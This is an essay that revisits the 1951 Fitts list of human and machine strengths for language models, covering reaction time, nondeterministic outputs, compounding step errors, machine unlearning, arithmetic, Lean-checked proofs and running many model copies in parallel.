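Nobody holds a small child answerable for a crash, and an agent probably has to understand reasons and respond to them before it makes sense to blame it. But this ability is only a minimum requirement for responsibility. An adult who barely meets it is as answerable as a genius, and a machine that met it would not become responsible by predicting better than people. Legislators could also make a machine liable without changing its abilities, as they did with companies, which can be sued although they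 have no minds of their own.

Holding a person responsible in name only can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Fitts and colleagues wrote in 1951 that people cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless they understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. Someone who has been idly watching a machine may lack that understanding. An employer who wants a controller to answer for a decision therefore has to give them the information, time and authority to make it.

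### Verdicts on the four parts of judgment

Machines have overtaken most people at prediction. Simple formulas were already matching or beating experts in the early 1950s. MAI-DxO's lead over generalist physicians is too large for the flaws in the test to explain, at least for diagnosis from written information. The best human forecasters are probably level with the best machines, which does not support the committee's view.

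Whether people or machines are better at weighing different kinds of error is a badly posed question. Given values for how bad each error is, a machine can apply them more consistently than a person, as GPT-5 applied the law. But no test of accuracy can establish that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and people who disagree about that will disagree about whether the person or the machine judged better.

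As the committee claimed, people still seem better than machines at noticing that a case lies outside their experience. The only direct comparison favours people, but it is small and old, and the radiologists who missed the gorilla suggest that any human lead may not be large. Stronger support comes from leading models in 2026, which still discounted clear evidence that they had been misinformed about where they were. A controlled test on new kinds of emergency could easily overturn this conclusion.

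The question of whether people or machines are better at answering for a decision is also badly posed, because accountability is not an ability. Even if the committee had given machines every task in the control tower, people would still have had to answer for the result.

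## The five abilities credited to machines

The machine half of the Fitts list describes equipment that follows fixed rules. A language model runs on such equipment but lacks some of its strengths. For example, a model can get a multiplication wrong even though the chip running it multiplies perfectly, because the model predicts the answer from what it learned in training. Engineers can often restore a missing strength by connecting the model to ordinary software, so a fair assessment has to consider the model both with and without that software.

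### Speed and force

Fitts and colleagues wrote that even under ideal conditions a person needs more than 0.1 seconds to start moving a control after a signal. They cited a 1947 experiment in which blindfolded, disoriented pilots had to level an aircraft once they could see again. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin when they saw only their instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they saw the ground.

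A large language model often takes longer than that, because it writes one token at a time and usually reasons in writing before it answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 tokens of reasoning per question and Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 13,775, although companies count tokens differently. The table assumes a speed of 100 tokens a second.

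| Responder | Time before acting |
|---|---|
| Robot controller updating 200 times a second | 0.005 seconds |
| Person under ideal conditions | over 0.1 seconds |
| Pilot recovering on instruments | 1.55 seconds |
| Language model writing 204 tokens | 2 seconds |
| Language model writing 13,775 tokens | 2 minutes 18 seconds |

The delay comes from the model's size and its written reasoning. Small learned systems can be very fast. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich raced a drone flown by a small network against three champion pilots, and the network won 15 of 25 races. It responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots.

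A large model can also leave the movements to a fast controller, as in the robot tests where models did better when they supervised such a controller. This makes each movement fast and smooth again, but if the plan is wrong, the robot still has to wait for the model to make a new plan.

### Sharing a tool with a robot

The robot controller in the table comes from *Fitts' List Revisited*, which tested whether a person or a robot should control a tool's position, and whether a person or a robot should control its force. Twenty-six people did a simulated polishing task. A robot arm held the tool over a flat screen showing three dark rectangles, which represented damage. Pressing the tool on a rectangle removed it, and pressing harder removed it faster, up to a limit of 40 newtons (about the weight of four kilograms). Pressing on a clean area created new damage. Each person did five trials under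 each of four arrangements.

| Position | Force | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The baseline |
| Person | Robot | Highest ratings for usefulness and satisfaction, and less physical effort than the baseline |
| Robot | Person | Most frustration, and more new damage than with the roles reversed |
| Robot | Robot, with a person supervising | Fastest and least physical effort, but people felt less useful |

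The researchers conclude that the list still applies, because people did better when they guided the tool and the robot pressed than when the robot guided and they pressed. The evidence is modest. The difference in new damage was only just significant (P = 0.04), and the two arrangements took about equally long. Neither was faster or more accurate than a person working alone.

The robot was fastest when it controlled both position and force, so the result does not suggest that people are better at positioning. But the researchers had tuned full robot control to work near the limit of human performance, and the robot followed a path they had prepared, so it didn't have to find the damage. They also added deliberate errors, which the supervisor had to stop by pressing a button. People may have done badly when the robot guided the tool because they had to keep reacting to its path. That would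 be a problem with dividing the task, which Dekker and Woods warned about, more than with the robot's positioning.

The robot did not learn, so the experiment supports the committee's claim about force only for conventional controllers. The experiment was also short, and after months of supervising, people might like it less.

### Identical questions, different answers

The committee expected machines to do routine work much more uniformly than people, with fewer errors and without getting bored. A language model does not get bored, but its output is less uniform than a 1951 machine's.

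Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. Every answer should therefore have been the same, but they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

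The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives the same result. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition therefore affects the result. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. The difference is tiny, but it can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and every later token depends on the one chosen.

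The lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same kind of fix to widely used software for running models.

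At higher temperatures, answers vary mainly because the software picks tokens at random. Rounding adds to the variation, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that its effect is largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and very small for those near 0 or 1.

A model that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. Wording can also change a model's answer, so Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question and estimated how often a model would answer every version correctly on all four attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt and got all 16 attempts right for an estimated 92.4% of the questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model, the figures were 68.7% and 18.6%.

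People who answered one version of each question once, without tools, were right 90.8% of the time. On single attempts, the best model made fewer errors than people. Selection affected the scores of both people and models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right. Nobody asked people the same question 16 times, so the test does not show that people are more consistent than models.

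Longer tasks give more opportunities for variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that the outcome changed on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the agent. Two other studies counted how often agents succeeded at least once and how often they succeeded every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary programs, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested agents on programming.

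| Agent and task | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-use agents, ten runs | about 78% of tasks | about 36% of tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra, programming, five runs | 36 tasks | 15 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5, programming, five runs | 47 tasks | 9 tasks |

Opus is better for users who can check several attempts and keep the best, while Astra is better for those who need the first attempt to work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger ones can approach a task in more ways.

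Ordinary software can restore much of the lost uniformity. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, had eight models repeatedly sort customer comments into themes. The results were more consistent when the agent stored its list of themes and the theme it had assigned to each comment, instead of starting over. If someone can state the whole routine as rules, a model can write a program for it once, and the program will do the same thing every time.

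### One error in a hundred steps

Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of completing t steps without an error is

p^t

With a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises this to about 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks.

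*LEAD* (2026) found that real errors are concentrated on a few hard steps, so two tasks with the same average accuracy per step can have very different chances of success. The formula also doesn't account for agents noticing and repairing some of their mistakes, as they can.

Repeating each step and taking a majority vote helps if the errors are independent. With a 1% error rate per step, at least two of three attempts fail about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 97%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided a very long puzzle into the smallest possible steps and combined several agents' answers to correct errors. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. This approach restores the reliability the committee had in mind, but it costs much more to run than a conventional program that solves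 the same puzzle.

### Storing briefly and erasing completely

Fitts and colleagues thought machines were better at holding information for one task and then clearing it for the next. People find it hard to forget on purpose. It can also be hard to tell whether they took something in, so controllers ask pilots to confirm critical information.

Machines' advantage in erasing information completely still holds for the text in a language model's context, which software can delete when a session ends, provided that nobody has kept a log. Facts in the model's weights are harder to erase, because each training example slightly changes a large share of the weights and later examples change the same ones again. Suppose one example raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and the next lowers it to 0.51. Subtracting 0.02 would not undo the first example, because the computer calculated the second change from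 weights that the first had already altered.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove what a model learned from particular data. Training a new model without the data is certain to work, but it takes a great deal of computation for a large model. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data among several smaller models, so that only those trained on the unwanted data need retraining. The drawback is that each model learns from less data.

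Cheaper methods continue training the existing model. One common version adjusts the weights to minimise

error on text to keep − λ × error on text to forget

where λ sets how strongly the training pushes the model away from the unwanted text. A large λ can damage other knowledge, while a small one may only stop the model from writing the fact.

Tests suggest that much of the information survives unlearning. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the rest returned to 88% of its original level.

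Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in the same year that compressing a model could bring back facts it had unlearned. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge remained. That rose to 83% after they rounded each weight to one of 16 values. Rounding can erase small changes to the weights. For example, unlearning may have moved a weight only from 0.412 to 0.396, and both round to 0.4. A model that no longer states a fact may therefore still contain it, though newer methods may do better.

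The committee credited machines with the ability to erase stored information completely. Learned systems lack this ability for anything stored in their weights, and in this respect they resemble people. Engineers can restore it by setting up a database for information they may need to delete and letting the model look it up there.

### Long arithmetic

The committee had no doubt that machines were better at deduction and computation, but a language model can make mistakes at both.

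In written addition, the last digit of the question can affect the first digit of the answer. For example, 3,456,789 plus 6,543,210 is 9,999,999, but raising the second number by one makes the sum 10,000,000. This is difficult for a model that answers at once, because it has to write the first digit before it has written any of the carries.

Models, like people, make fewer mistakes when they write out the steps. Of Kelly and colleagues' mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 97.5% correctly on all 16 attempts with extensive reasoning, and 55.1% with little. But each written step is another chance for error. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit products. At 99.9% accuracy per product, all 400 would be right only about 67% of the time, without counting errors in addition. Some of the smaller models in Kelly and colleagues' study worked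 out the correct answer and then wrote a different one.

A calculator almost completely solves the model's problem with arithmetic. The model writes the calculation in an agreed format, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. For longer problems, the model can write and run a program. It can still set up the wrong calculation, but the arithmetic will be right.

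### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof checkers automate the checking of logic, much as calculators automate arithmetic. The best known is Lean, introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean addresses a shortage of trust, since no mathematician can personally check every result others produce.

A Lean user writes both a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that only a small core program, the kernel, has to be correct for the check to be reliable, and that other programs can recheck the proof independently. Someone still has to make sure that the formal theorem means the same as the original problem.

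A model working with Lean can try a doubtful step at little risk, because Lean rejects invalid steps and the model can use the error message to try again. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company wrote the results out fully in Lean.

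On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, fully solved 63% of the 372, and proved special cases of another 27%. It also reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on its construction. Fourteen more papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. A complete Lean proof cannot contain this kind of error because Lean would reject the invalid step.

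These results belong under deduction because each theorem follows from axioms by rules of logic, however the model found the proof. The search for a proof uses something like induction, since the model has learned from earlier proofs which steps tend to work.

The committee wrote that a machine could examine all the possible deductions from a set of postulates. For most theorems, there are far too many to check. If each step of a 30-step proof offers ten choices, there are 10³⁰ sequences, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years. A learned system makes the search practical by trying the most likely steps first. On this item, a model paired with a proof checker is much stronger than the machines of 1951, and stronger than either part alone.

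### One model and many copies

Fitts and colleagues compared a person to a "one-channel computer" that can attend to only one demanding problem at a time. A single run of a language model has a similar limit because it writes one sequence of tokens. It must do several tasks in turn, and the text of each adds irrelevant material to the context of the others.

The committee's only remedy for the human limit was to add more people. Developers can add copies of a model without training each one. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, standard software on one graphics chip answered 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds. OpenAI's mathematical results took the equivalent of about three hours each, so one copy would have needed about 46 days to produce all 372 one after another. With 372 copies working at once, they could all be finished in the time taken by the slowest problem.

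Copies help less when parts of a task depend on each other. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among n copies and the rest has to happen in order, the whole task goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

With 90% of the work divisible, 100 copies are only about nine times as fast as one.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens majority votes. Even different models do this. Of Kelly and colleagues' 18 models, 15 failed the same one of four similar questions about spatial relations, while the other three questions caused few errors.

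Machines are still better than humans at doing many things at once, but copies of a model that share a task need coordination. Two copies controlling neighbouring areas might each assign an aircraft to the same block of airspace. Fitts and colleagues wanted machines to make this error impossible for human controllers. An ordinary database can prevent it by letting only one copy reserve a block at a time.
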